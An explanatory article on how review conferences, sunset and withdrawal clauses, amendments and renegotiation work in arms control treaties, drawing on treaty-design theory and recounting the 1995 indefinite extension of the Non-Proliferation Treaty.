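# Review conferences, sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation of security treaties

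## What do review, expiry and renegotiation clauses do?

Review, expiry and renegotiation clauses set in advance when a treaty's parties will reconsider it and what they may then decide. They are common in arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit, ban or destroy weapons. A treaty's obligations are fixed when negotiators finish the text, but technology and the relative power of states keep changing. Engineers build weapons that fit none of the treaty's definitions, chemists find new ways to make a banned substance, and states that were weak when they signed grow strong enough to want better terms. Governments have several legal devices for dealing with such changes, and people often confuse them, partly because more than one can come up at the same meeting. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently proposed the same devices for a treaty limiting the training of advanced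 AI systems, though no binding treaty of that kind exists.

### One treaty in its tenth year

Suppose thirty states agree to keep no more than 200 long-range missiles each. Nine years later, one of them fields a rocket-launched glider that flies as far as the missiles do but that the treaty's definition of "missile" doesn't cover.

In year ten the parties might hold a *review conference*, a scheduled meeting to examine how the treaty is working. Delegates would discuss the missile counts, the complaints and the glider. They might adopt a *final document*, an agreed text that records their assessment and any new promises, perhaps including one to count gliders along with missiles. The treaty's text would stay the same, because a review conference cannot by itself amend it.

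To change the text, the parties need an *amendment*. They would add gliders to the definition, and their governments would then have to ratify the change, or confirm it through domestic procedures such as a vote in parliament. *Renegotiation* is broader because the parties reopen the obligations themselves, including the figure of 200, either at a time the treaty sets or because someone asks. The result may be an amendment, a replacement treaty or nothing.

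The remaining devices concern how long the treaty lasts and for whom. Under a *sunset clause*, also called an expiry clause, the treaty ends on its tenth anniversary unless the parties act, after which a state may lawfully own more than 200 missiles. An *extension* is a decision to keep the treaty running for, say, five more years. It doesn't change the terms, so the limit stays at 200 and still doesn't cover the glider. A *withdrawal clause* lets a single party leave. A government alarmed by the glider can do so once it has given notice and the notice period has passed, but the other twenty-nine parties remain bound to one another by the limit.

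### Six clauses in five treaties

Real treaties mix these devices. The oldest of the five in the table is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in 1959 to reserve the continent for peaceful purposes. It entered into force in 1961 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023), and East Germany's law gazette prints its review clause in English (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968. Its members other than the five recognised nuclear powers forgo nuclear weapons, and all of them promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Both of its clauses in the table appear in the copy published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

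The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has a standing organisation to verify the ban. Its review clause is in *Article VIII* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). New START, the most recent of these treaties, is a 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, "The World and Japan" Database).

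| Clause | What is scheduled | When | Who decides | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VIII.3 | A conference to review the treaty's operation | Five years after entry into force; then at five-year intervals on request | The first is automatic; a majority of parties can call each later one | The treaty continues |
| NPT, Article X.2 | One conference on the treaty's duration | Twenty-five years after entry into force | A majority of the parties | The text gives no answer |
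| BWC, Article XII | A conference to review the convention's operation | Five years after entry into force, or earlier on request | The first is automatic; a majority of parties can bring it forward | The convention continues |
| CWC, Article VIII.22 | A special session to review the convention's operation | Within a year after the fifth and tenth years; then every five years | Automatic unless the parties decide otherwise; decisions by consensus if possible, or else by two-thirds vote | The convention continues |
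| New START, Article XIV.2 | The end of the treaty, with an option to extend | Ten years after entry into force; extension of at most five years | The two parties jointly | The treaty ends |
| Antarctic Treaty, Article XII.2 | A review conference, only on request | Any time after thirty years, so from 1991 | Any one party entitled to attend the treaty's regular consultative meetings | The treaty continues |

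The five-year rhythm of reviews is partly a matter of habit. Only the CWC requires repeated reviews unless its parties decide to stop them. After the NPT's first review, another conference is held only if a majority of parties asks for one. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention provides for a single conference, and the parties have arranged the later ones by their own decisions, although UNODA's summary of the treaty's articles, *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes a review "every five years". The difference has mattered little in practice, since governments have kept convening all three series.

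Reviews serve much the same purpose everywhere. *Preparing for Success at the Fifth Review Conference of the CWC* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two tasks for the conference: looking back over the past five years of implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and charting its future course. The conference had one week for both. Amendments are handled separately. Under *Article XV*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, only an Amendment Conference may consider a proposed amendment, and it meets only if a third of the parties support taking the proposal further.

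### When the parties fail to agree

As the last column of the table shows, disagreement at a review leaves the treaty unchanged in four of the six rows, because the treaty's duration never depended on the review. The CWC, for example, is of unlimited duration, according to *Article XVI* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and disagreement at a review session doesn't change that. When diplomats call a review conference a failure, they normally mean that it produced no agreed final document. The NPT conference of August 2022 failed in this sense, closing after four weeks without a final document because Russia objected, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Every party had the same treaty obligations afterwards as before.

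New START had the opposite default. It would lapse after ten years unless a later agreement replaced it, and the two governments could extend it once, by up to five years. They extended it on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline, to 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. To keep the legal limits in force after that date, the parties would have needed a new treaty or an amendment to the duration clause. The extension clause did not require ratification, but under Article XV an amendment enters into force by the same procedure as the treaty itself, which means both sides must ratify it.

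If a government refuses to agree at a review, the existing text stays in force, including its outdated parts, whereas the same refusal at an expiry date ends the whole text, including its sound parts. A state content with the treaty can therefore let a review fail and its legal position doesn't change, but under a sunset clause it needs the other side's consent to keep the treaty in force.

Article X.2 of the NPT falls between the two. It required the parties to decide, after twenty-five years, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, and it gave them no option to end it. The article does not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. One could argue that the treaty would have lapsed because its first term had run out, or that it would have continued until the conference reached a decision. The parties chose indefinite duration in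 1995, so the question did not have to be resolved.

A treaty can remain legally in force after parts of it have stopped working. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and the United States followed, which ended inspections and data exchanges three years before the treaty expired.

### The default rules of treaty law

General treaty law governs questions that a treaty's own text does not cover. Much of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980. The Convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it bound them, which excludes the NPT, the BWC and the Antarctic Treaty. Its rules apply to those three only to the extent that they are also customary law, meaning practice that states accept as obligatory.

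Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party can end or leave a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the convention provides. Article 54 sets out the two ordinary ways. The parties can follow the treaty's own terms, such as an expiry date or a withdrawal clause, or they can all consent to end it at any time. The thirty states with the missile limit could drop it in year three if they all agreed. Ending a treaty in either way frees the parties from performing it any further but does not affect the rights and legal situations that arose while it was in force.

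For treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Arms control negotiators typically set shorter periods in their own withdrawal clauses. The NPT and New START require three months' notice and the CWC ninety days. These periods are also short compared with those in treaties generally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a sample of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period was at the 28th percentile. All three treaties also require the departing state to describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. Each state judges for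 itself whether such events have occurred, but others may dispute the withdrawal. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

Article 62, on a *fundamental change of circumstances*, gives states only a narrow right to abandon outdated treaties. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state whose own breach caused the change cannot rely on Article 62.

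The glider would almost certainly fail this test. It makes the missile treaty less useful, but it doesn't make the duty to keep to 200 missiles any heavier. The change must also have been unforeseen, which is hard to argue for any treaty about technology. The CWC's review clause requires the parties to take scientific and technological developments into account, and a government that signed such a clause would have trouble arguing later that it never expected any.

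Finke applies Article 62 to an imagined agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI systems. He thinks members would most likely invoke it if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than they have. That would clearly matter to the members, but Finke's scenario assumes from the start that some capable states stay outside, and the more openly negotiators discuss that danger, the harder it is to call it unforeseen. Drafters worried about outsiders would do better to include an exit clause for that case than to rely on Article 62.

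Even a state with a good case must notify the other parties in writing, wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency, and seek a peaceful settlement if anyone objects. It can also lose the right to make that case if it learns of the change but keeps acting as though the treaty still held.

Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it unless the treaty provides otherwise. If eighteen of the thirty states ratified the change on gliders, the other twelve would keep the old definition, and both versions of the treaty would be in force at once. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this split by treating a party as having withdrawn if it has not ratified an amendment within two years of the amendment's entry into force.

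### Legal promises, political promises and consensus

A treaty in force is legally binding. Its parties must perform it in good faith, and if one commits a serious breach, the others gain legal remedies, including a right to suspend or end the treaty under certain conditions. A commitment is *politically binding* when governments have promised it without making it enforceable as treaty law. Most of what a final document contains is politically binding. A government that ignores such a promise has not broken the treaty, though it may damage its reputation and lose its partners' patience.

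In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, treats this as a voluntary arrangement that would preserve some predictability even without full verification. The warhead limits would have stayed the same, but the inspection rights and the three months' notice required for withdrawal would have ended with the treaty.

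The line between the two kinds of promise is not always clear. Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention* requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. If all thirty states declared in a final document that they understood "missile" to include gliders, that declaration would carry some legal weight. How much is debatable, because a reading far from the word's ordinary meaning starts to look like an unratified amendment.

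Conferences usually adopt final documents by *consensus*, which means that no party formally objects. Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote, in which every government must say yes. A delegation can dislike much of the text, explain its reservations in a closing speech and still let the document through by staying silent when the chair asks for objections. Delegates have also found ways to include text that lacks consensus. At the 2010 NPT conference, according to NTI, the parties adopted 64 conclusions and recommendations for future action by consensus but only "took note" of the backward-looking review, which a footnote described as the conference president's own responsibility. This allowed passages with majority support, including specific timelines for disarmament, to appear in a document that some governments would otherwise have blocked.

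## Why would states limit how long a treaty lasts?

Governments usually set an end date for their treaties, which seems odd when they want to keep them. Many scholars of international relations hold that a state makes its promises believable by binding itself, and a permanent treaty binds it more firmly than a ten-year one. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one runs for a finite term. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have a termination date, she reports in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design.

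Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) uses a formal model to argue that states limit a treaty's length because they often sign without knowing who will gain most. They agree for a limited term, see how the benefits are distributed and then renegotiate. A government that would refuse such a gamble if it were permanent may accept it for ten years.

### Learning who gains

Koremenos's model has two states and an agreement that would benefit both. The states can agree on how they expect to divide the gain, but the actual division may differ. They could in principle write a provision for every contingency, but she assumes that this would be too burdensome. She treats an agreement as what economists call an *experience good*, something whose quality buyers learn only by using it, such as a restaurant meal.

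Reading notes on the article, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), list her other assumptions. Both states care about the future and dislike risk. Negotiating, renegotiating or breaking an agreement has some downside for them. They start with the same beliefs about what they don't know and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

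The simplest version of the model has two periods. Once the states have settled on an expected division of the gain, they choose between one agreement covering both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. If their choices don't match, there is no agreement. A state that has signed for both periods can still break the agreement halfway and force new talks, but it suffers a loss for doing so. In a version with no final period, the states can sign a permanent agreement at the outset or a finite one followed by a permanent one, and they must also pick the date of the renegotiation. One renegotiation is enough because the states only have to learn how the agreement divides the gain. Koremenos found this pattern in the NPT, which required its parties to decide after twenty-five years how long it would last.

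A short term is more attractive when *agreement uncertainty*, the spread of possible divisions of the gains, is wide, because states then place more value on a chance to correct a bad result. It is less attractive when there is more *noise*, or variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Suppose two countries share a fishery under a quota, and one country's catch collapses. The quota may be at fault, or the water may have warmed. If the parties can't tell which, they have learned little by waiting and have less reason to schedule a renegotiation. States also have more reason to choose a permanent agreement when renegotiating is burdensome.

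### A gain of 100

Suppose an agreement yields a gain of 100 a year, which two states split equally until a shock gives one of them 80 and the other 20. When they sign, each state thinks it is equally likely to get either share, so on average each still expects 50. We can represent their dislike of risk by valuing a gain at its square root, which makes each additional unit matter less than the one before. The square roots of 80 and 20 are about 8.94 and 4.47, and their average is 6.71, the square root of 45. Each state would therefore be as content with a certain 45 as with the gamble.

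Restoring the equal split gives each state a certain 50, less the cost of the talks. Renegotiation therefore pays if it costs each state less than 5 a year. If the corrected split lasted ten years and the states could spread the cost evenly over them, each could spend up to 50 on the talks. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares clauses of this kind to insurance policies. In those terms, 5 a year is the highest premium either state would pay. The premium rises quickly with the size of the possible shock:

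| Split after the shock | What the gamble is worth to each state | Highest yearly cost at which renegotiation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 80/20 | 45 | 5 |
| 90/10 | 40 | 10 |

These figures depend on both states seeing exactly what the shock did. If noise hides its effect half the time, and in those cases the talks use up resources but leave the split at 80/20, the most each state would give up for talks falls from 5 to about 2.3. A state indifferent to risk would value the gamble at its average of 50 and give up nothing to avoid it.

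The states have to agree to this before the shock. Afterwards, the state receiving 80 would rather keep the treaty as it is, and if the treaty is permanent, it can refuse to renegotiate. A review conference may help the parties learn how the gains are being divided, but an approaching expiry date also puts pressure on the state with the larger share to give some of it back.

### Do real agreements follow the pattern?

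In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested a related argument on a random sample of agreements from the same four fields. She found that finite terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and states were more risk-averse, and less common where the cost was higher. She considered this strong support for the predictions.

How far to trust the result depends on how uncertainty and attitudes to risk were measured. For uncertainty, Koremenos relied on coders who assessed each agreement's circumstances. To give a high rating, a coder had to argue that shocks could substantially change the distribution of gains over time, or that there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Attitudes to risk are harder to observe. Her 2005 article cites research, associated with the political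 scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that infers a government's appetite for risk from the alliances it chooses. Alliances are at best an indirect guide to the same government's attitude to risk in other areas, such as fishing quotas.

Koremenos's larger dataset contains 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004, and the coders found high uncertainty behind 60 per cent of them. One set of coders rated the circumstances and another recorded the treaty's provisions, so those rating uncertainty could not infer it from an end date. Hindsight could still bias their ratings, because a coder who knows that the price of a commodity later collapsed can easily argue that the negotiators faced an unpredictable market. Among the 76 agreements that include the United States, those that presidents concluded without a two-thirds Senate vote were far more likely than formal treaties both to involve high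 uncertainty and to have an end date.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee, and each exporter's quota determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were expanding fast and wanted room to grow. Koremenos argues that this dispute would have been intractable without a limited term. The parties altered the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share of the total had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States, a coffee importer, had a different reason to prefer a limited term. It was setting aside its free-market principles to protect Latin American economies during the Cold War, and probably would not have joined a permanent cartel.

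Coffee fits the 80/20 example only in part. In the example, neither state knows which way the shock will go, but the coffee producers could already see African output rising. They disagreed about whether the quotas should change to reflect this.

Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam raise a different objection in *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*. They argue that duration also depends significantly on *institutional context*, the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, including any earlier agreements between the same partners. For example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, revising the products and quantities each time. Counting these as four separate decisions under uncertainty makes the evidence for Koremenos's model look stronger than it is, because by the fourth agreement both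 governments knew a good deal about how such deals worked. They may have kept the agreements short out of habit, or because supply and demand changed every few years. The objection doesn't refute the model, since states also learn from earlier agreements, but it does mean that an end date is weak evidence of what the negotiators were unsure about.

### When governments actually renegotiate

Governments may not use a clause that invites renegotiation, and bilateral investment treaties offer evidence on when they do. These treaties protect each country's investors in the other and often let them take the host government to international arbitration. Almost all have an initial term, usually ten years, after which the parties can withdraw or seek new terms. Of roughly 2,000 that entered into force between 1962 and 2007, governments had renegotiated 177 by 2010. About a quarter of the renegotiations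 took place in a treaty's first nine years, before the usual term ended.

Governments were more likely to renegotiate treaties after investors brought arbitration claims against them. Statistical estimates suggest that over thirty years governments renegotiate about 15 per cent of treaties whose parties have faced no recent claims, compared with about 25 per cent of those whose parties have faced at least three claims in the previous three years. A rise in claims worldwide had no such effect. Governments therefore learned, as Koremenos's model predicts, but mostly from claims against themselves.

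South Africa reconsidered its investment treaties after European mining investors challenged its rules on black economic empowerment. An official review later found that the government had not understood the nature and consequences of such treaties when it signed them in the mid-1990s. This case does not fit the model's assumption that both states know from the start what they are uncertain about. A government that sees no danger in a treaty has no reason to make concessions to get a shorter term. The information that changed the government's mind also came from disputes, which do not arise on a ten-year schedule.

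Political changes also made renegotiation more likely. When a party to an investment treaty joined the European Union, the chance of renegotiation within thirty years was about 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for other treaties. Shifts between left-wing and right-wing governments raised the chance as well, but a change in the two countries' relative wealth had no measurable effect.

### Rising powers and the price of leaving

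That last finding is relevant to another explanation for short treaties. Timothy Meyer, a legal scholar, argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) that states design agreements with future shifts in power in mind. A state that expects to grow stronger could get better terms later, so it loses something by signing a treaty that is hard to leave. It will therefore often demand a larger share of the benefits now or an easier way out. A sunset clause makes leaving easier, as does a withdrawal clause or an agreement that isn't legally binding.

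Suppose two states again share a yearly gain of 100, but both expect that in ten years one of them will be strong enough to insist on 70. Over twenty years, the rising state could get 50 a year for the first ten and 70 a year for the rest, an average of 60 without discounting. It would reject an equal split fixed for all twenty years, but would accept either a fixed 60/40 split or an equal split that expires after ten years. The declining state expects an average of 40 under either deal it would accept, so the two can settle on a short treaty even though both are certain about the future.

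In Koremenos's model, both states want a short treaty because either might be the unlucky one. In Meyer's argument, the rising state wants it and the declining state concedes it to keep a larger share for now. Both explanations could produce an identical clause, so counting finite treaties can't separate them very well, particularly if coders treat any expected change in the distribution of gains as uncertainty. The investment treaties are some evidence against the importance of power, since changes in relative wealth did not lead to renegotiation. But those results are about what governments did with existing treaties, while Meyer's argument is about how they design new ones. Income per head is also a poor measure of the strength that matters in a security negotiation.

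The two explanations also differ on what happens when the treaty expires. Koremenos assumes that renegotiating states take account of what they have learned but not of any change in bargaining power, so they can go back to an equal split. If power has shifted, the stronger state will ask for 70. It may also prefer no treaty to anything less, in which case the weaker state loses the treaty's limits as well as its share.

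### Longer treaties are harder to agree

A short term can also make the first agreement easier to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two problems. States first have to agree on one of many possible deals, which they rank differently, and then keep one another from cheating on it. Earlier theorists concentrated on cheating and concluded that cooperation is easier when there is a long *shadow of the future*, meaning that states expect to deal with each other for a long time and care about the results. A state that expects many more years of benefits has more to lose if its partner retaliates.

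Fearon accepts this but points out that a long future also raises the stakes of the initial bargain. Suppose two states must split 100 a year either 60/40 or 40/60. Each could sign today on the other's terms and receive 40 a year, or give up the first year's 40 in the hope that the other gives way. If the treaty lasts one year, winning adds only 20, so holding out makes no sense. If it lasts thirty years, winning adds 600, and holding out is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success. The other state can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years and get nothing. Fearon suggests that this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

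David Bearce, Cody Eldredge and Brandy Jolliff tested the idea in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), using a random sample of agreements across different fields. Agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a finite term or an otherwise short expected life, a difference in the direction Fearon's argument predicts. The end date may not explain the whole difference, because governments may choose permanent terms for the subjects they find most important, and those would take longer to negotiate anyway.

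Negotiators who limit a treaty's duration have to bargain again later. If a permanent treaty takes four years to negotiate and each ten-year treaty takes two, the ten-year treaties will have taken as much negotiating time by the end of the second round and more by the end of the third. The initial saving in time may be even smaller if states expect the next treaty to start from the terms of this one, because each then has reason to fight over those terms as though they were permanent.

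### Cheating is a different problem

In the 80/20 example, the shock changes who benefits, but both states carry out the agreement. In a security treaty, much of the fear is that another party will secretly keep weapons it promised to give up, and letting the treaty expire doesn't reveal whether it has.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) distinguishes disputes over the division of gains from the problem of enforcement, and uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about what other governments are doing. Her theory links finite terms to uncertainty about the world. She expects monitoring, punishment and procedures for settling disputes when governments worry about cheating. The disarmament agreements in her sample fit this expectation. About 63 per cent of them formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than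 a quarter of other security agreements, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*.

A short term can make cheating more attractive. Suppose an arms treaty is worth 10 a year to each party, and a state can gain an extra 25 by cheating for one year, after which the others find out and the treaty collapses. The state would lose 100 if the treaty would otherwise have lasted ten more years, but only 20 if it would have lasted two, which is less than it gained by cheating. A government that expects its rival to cheat near the end has less reason to comply in the years before that, which can in turn weaken compliance in still earlier years. The parties can avoid this if they expect to extend or replace the treaty, because they then still have future benefits to lose. But they may stop expecting that when relations are bad, which is also when they have most reason to fear cheating.

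Noise is another difficulty in applying the learning model to security treaties. Coffee exporters could look up their sales, but members of an arms treaty who have gone ten years without a war can't easily tell whether to credit the treaty, the fear of retaliation or luck. By Koremenos's reasoning, so much noise should make a limited term less useful, yet she notes that the superpowers often gave their arms control treaties finite terms.

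One plausible reason is that time-limited treaties such as New START cap the numbers of particular weapons, and the value of a given number to each side changes as new weapons appear. In the example of the thirty states and their 200 missiles, the state that fields the rocket-launched glider gains an advantage without breaking the treaty. The others can measure that advantage fairly well, and an expiry date gives them a chance to bargain over it. A treaty that bans a class of weapons for everyone has less of this problem, because every party's allowance stays at zero. The main worry is then cheating, which a permanent treaty with good inspections addresses better than one that expires. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are both permanent, though only the chemical one has inspectors. The NPT, whose ban exempts five of its members, began with a limited term.

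## How did the Non-Proliferation Treaty go from 25 years to permanent?

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, and both wanted it to last indefinitely. Neither their first drafts, in 1965, nor the identical texts they presented in August 1967 had an end date. A country could leave only through the withdrawal clause. Several countries that would have to forgo nuclear weapons, including some American allies, objected to those terms.

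### Why twenty-five years

In early 1967 two US allies, Italy and Japan, suggested that a party should be free to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress towards disarmament within five years. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the chief American negotiator, William Foster, told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would not negotiate on this, according to a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025). The United States instead offered a review conference after five years. It had wanted such a conference since 1965, and the Soviet Union had accepted one in exchange for a concession on amendments. ACDA concedes that the offer did not entirely satisfy the non-nuclear countries.

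Governments' objections to a permanent treaty went beyond disarmament. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes an Italian delegate who warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst as technology and politics changed. The Swiss government thought nuclear science too unpredictable for a permanent commitment and wanted a fixed term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal. Some governments also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb if the world became more dangerous. Australia's prime minister opposed giving up that option even for twenty-five years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

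A fixed term also had dangers. Governments would have to repeat the whole political struggle to renew the treaty, and any state that expected it to end would feel pressure to have a weapon ready by then. To avoid these problems, Italy proposed in October 1967 that the treaty run for a set number of years and then renew itself for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving.

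In January 1968 the Americans and Soviets settled on a different compromise, under which the treaty would last twenty-five years and a conference would then decide how much longer it should continue. Spain had suggested twenty years. The American delegate said the treaty had to last long enough to be a stable foundation for nuclear disarmament. Egypt's delegate said his country could accept the clause if it could not be used to end the treaty after twenty-five years.

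### What Article X.2 allowed

Article X.2 let the parties make the treaty permanent, extend it for one fixed period after which it would end, or extend it for a series of fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all the parties, including those that stayed away, which in 1995 meant 90 of 178. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against.

In a 1989 article, Graham, then ACDA's general counsel, argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension because doing so would amount to amending the treaty. An amendment needed the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. If he was right, states that wanted disarmament promises in return for an extension would have to put them in a separate document.

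Graham also argued that if the conference failed to decide, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. He cited Egypt's statement and American testimony from the ratification hearings. India's prime minister and a Nigerian delegate, however, had both told the United Nations in 1988 that the treaty would expire in 1995. As a government lawyer, Graham had an interest in his reading, and the wording doesn't wholly support it, since a treaty that continues anyway hardly needs to be "extended". But his reading gained some support when the twenty-five years ran out on 5 March 1995 and the parties kept treating the treaty as in force until they made their decision in May.

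The option of successive periods caused a further dispute because Article X.2 doesn't specify how one period would lead to the next. At a preparatory meeting in September 1994, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, proposed two versions of rolling 25-year terms. In the first, each new term would begin unless a majority voted to stop it, while in the second it would begin only if a majority voted for it. Had the number of parties stayed at 178, opponents would have needed 90 votes to end the treaty under the first version, but under the second, 89 parties could have ended it by not voting.

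South Africa's diplomats at first favoured the second version. Jean du Preez, who was then responsible for the NPT in the foreign ministry, recalls a February 1995 memorandum that recommended 15-year terms, each requiring a positive vote. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) explains that this appealed to states that wanted the treaty to last but also wanted a way to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The foreign minister never formally approved the memorandum.

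### Four weeks in New York

The nuclear powers made several concessions just before the conference opened. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, records that between 4 and 11 April Britain announced it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs and, along with France, stopped asking for safety tests to be exempt from a planned ban on nuclear testing. The UN Security Council also adopted a resolution on assurances to states without nuclear weapons.

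On 17 April, 175 of the 178 parties met in New York. Of the 116 that spoke in the opening debate, about 80 supported indefinite extension in some form, ten opposed it and seven backed alternatives (Rauf and Johnson, *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 1995). The rest were undecided. Supporters were about ten short of a majority, but many states had not yet spoken.

Canada took charge of finding the missing votes. It collected signatures for a one-sentence resolution that Britain had drafted to make the treaty permanent. It had 65 signatures on 1 May, 90 on 4 May and 103 the next day, when it presented the resolution. Australia, Sweden and some others had delayed signing because they feared that an early majority would end the talks on disarmament promises.

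Accounts differ on how solid this majority was. Du Preez says that Canada kept the list private, and that many non-aligned signatories had no instructions from their capitals and would probably have voted for something else. Rauf and Johnson write that the list was read out to the whole conference on 5 May. Rauf had served on the Canadian delegation and du Preez on the South African one, so each had a reason to remember the list as he does. Du Preez also cites a count by two advocacy groups that found only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, but that count excludes states that wanted the treaty to be permanent with promises attached.

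By 5 May, the conference had two rival proposals. Mexico proposed making the treaty permanent and urging the nuclear powers to take specific steps, including a test ban. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed 25-year terms that would renew automatically unless a majority objected. These states had failed to win over the rest of the Non-Aligned Movement at a meeting in Bandung in late April, where Benin and South Africa led the support for indefinite extension.

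South Africa had changed its position two weeks before the conference. At a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled colleagues who wanted a limited extension. He considered the treaty too important to put at risk and proposed supporting a permanent extension, together with a set of principles that would carry moral weight. His officials drafted the principles overnight. On 19 April the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, presented them to the conference as a "yardstick" for judging every party's conduct and called for stronger reviews.

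The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, thought a divided vote would damage the treaty. From the second week he negotiated privately with about 25 delegations, using South African drafts. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), which he wrote with a UN colleague, describes the process. He chose to settle the promises first and the treaty's duration last. On 8 May, with no consensus on any of the three proposals, he obtained a 48-hour delay.

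Dhanapala then had to find wording that opponents would accept. His first draft had the conference deciding "by consensus" that a majority favoured indefinite extension. Some states objected because they accepted that the majority existed but did not want to be counted as part of it. He dropped the phrase, and in the final text the conference declared only that a majority existed and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. This wording also meant that the conference did not have to settle whether to vote openly or in secret, which delegates never agreed on. Powerful states were putting heavy pressure on smaller ones, and even some supporters of a permanent treaty had wanted a secret ballot.

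Egypt and thirteen other Arab states nearly derailed the agreement on 9 May with a resolution criticising Israel, which had never joined the NPT and operated nuclear facilities without international inspection. The United States would not accept a text that named Israel. After another day's delay, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to sponsor a version that did not name Israel. On 11 May the conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution, all without a vote.

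### What the parties promised

| Part of the package | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1: strengthened review | A conference every five years, with at least three preparatory meetings; discussion of future steps as well as past conduct | Politically binding |
| Decision 2: principles and objectives | A test-ban treaty by 1996; talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons; "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals | Politically binding |
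| Decision 3: extension | The NPT continues indefinitely | Legally binding |
| Resolution on the Middle East | A regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; a call for all states to join the NPT | Politically binding |

The preamble to the extension decision mentions the first two decisions, and delegates soon disagreed about whether this made the extension conditional. Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Graham, by then a senior member of the American delegation, said the negotiators had deliberately made it unconditional. Graham had the better legal argument, because a preamble that refers to other promises does not make the treaty's duration depend on them. But Iran had a point about the politics, since the Acronym Institute estimates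 that as many as a third of the parties would not have accepted the extension without the other decisions.

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension. On 13 June France announced up to eight tests. Neither had clearly broken a promise, since under the principles they were expected only to exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. China maintained that it was showing restraint by testing as little as it needed to.

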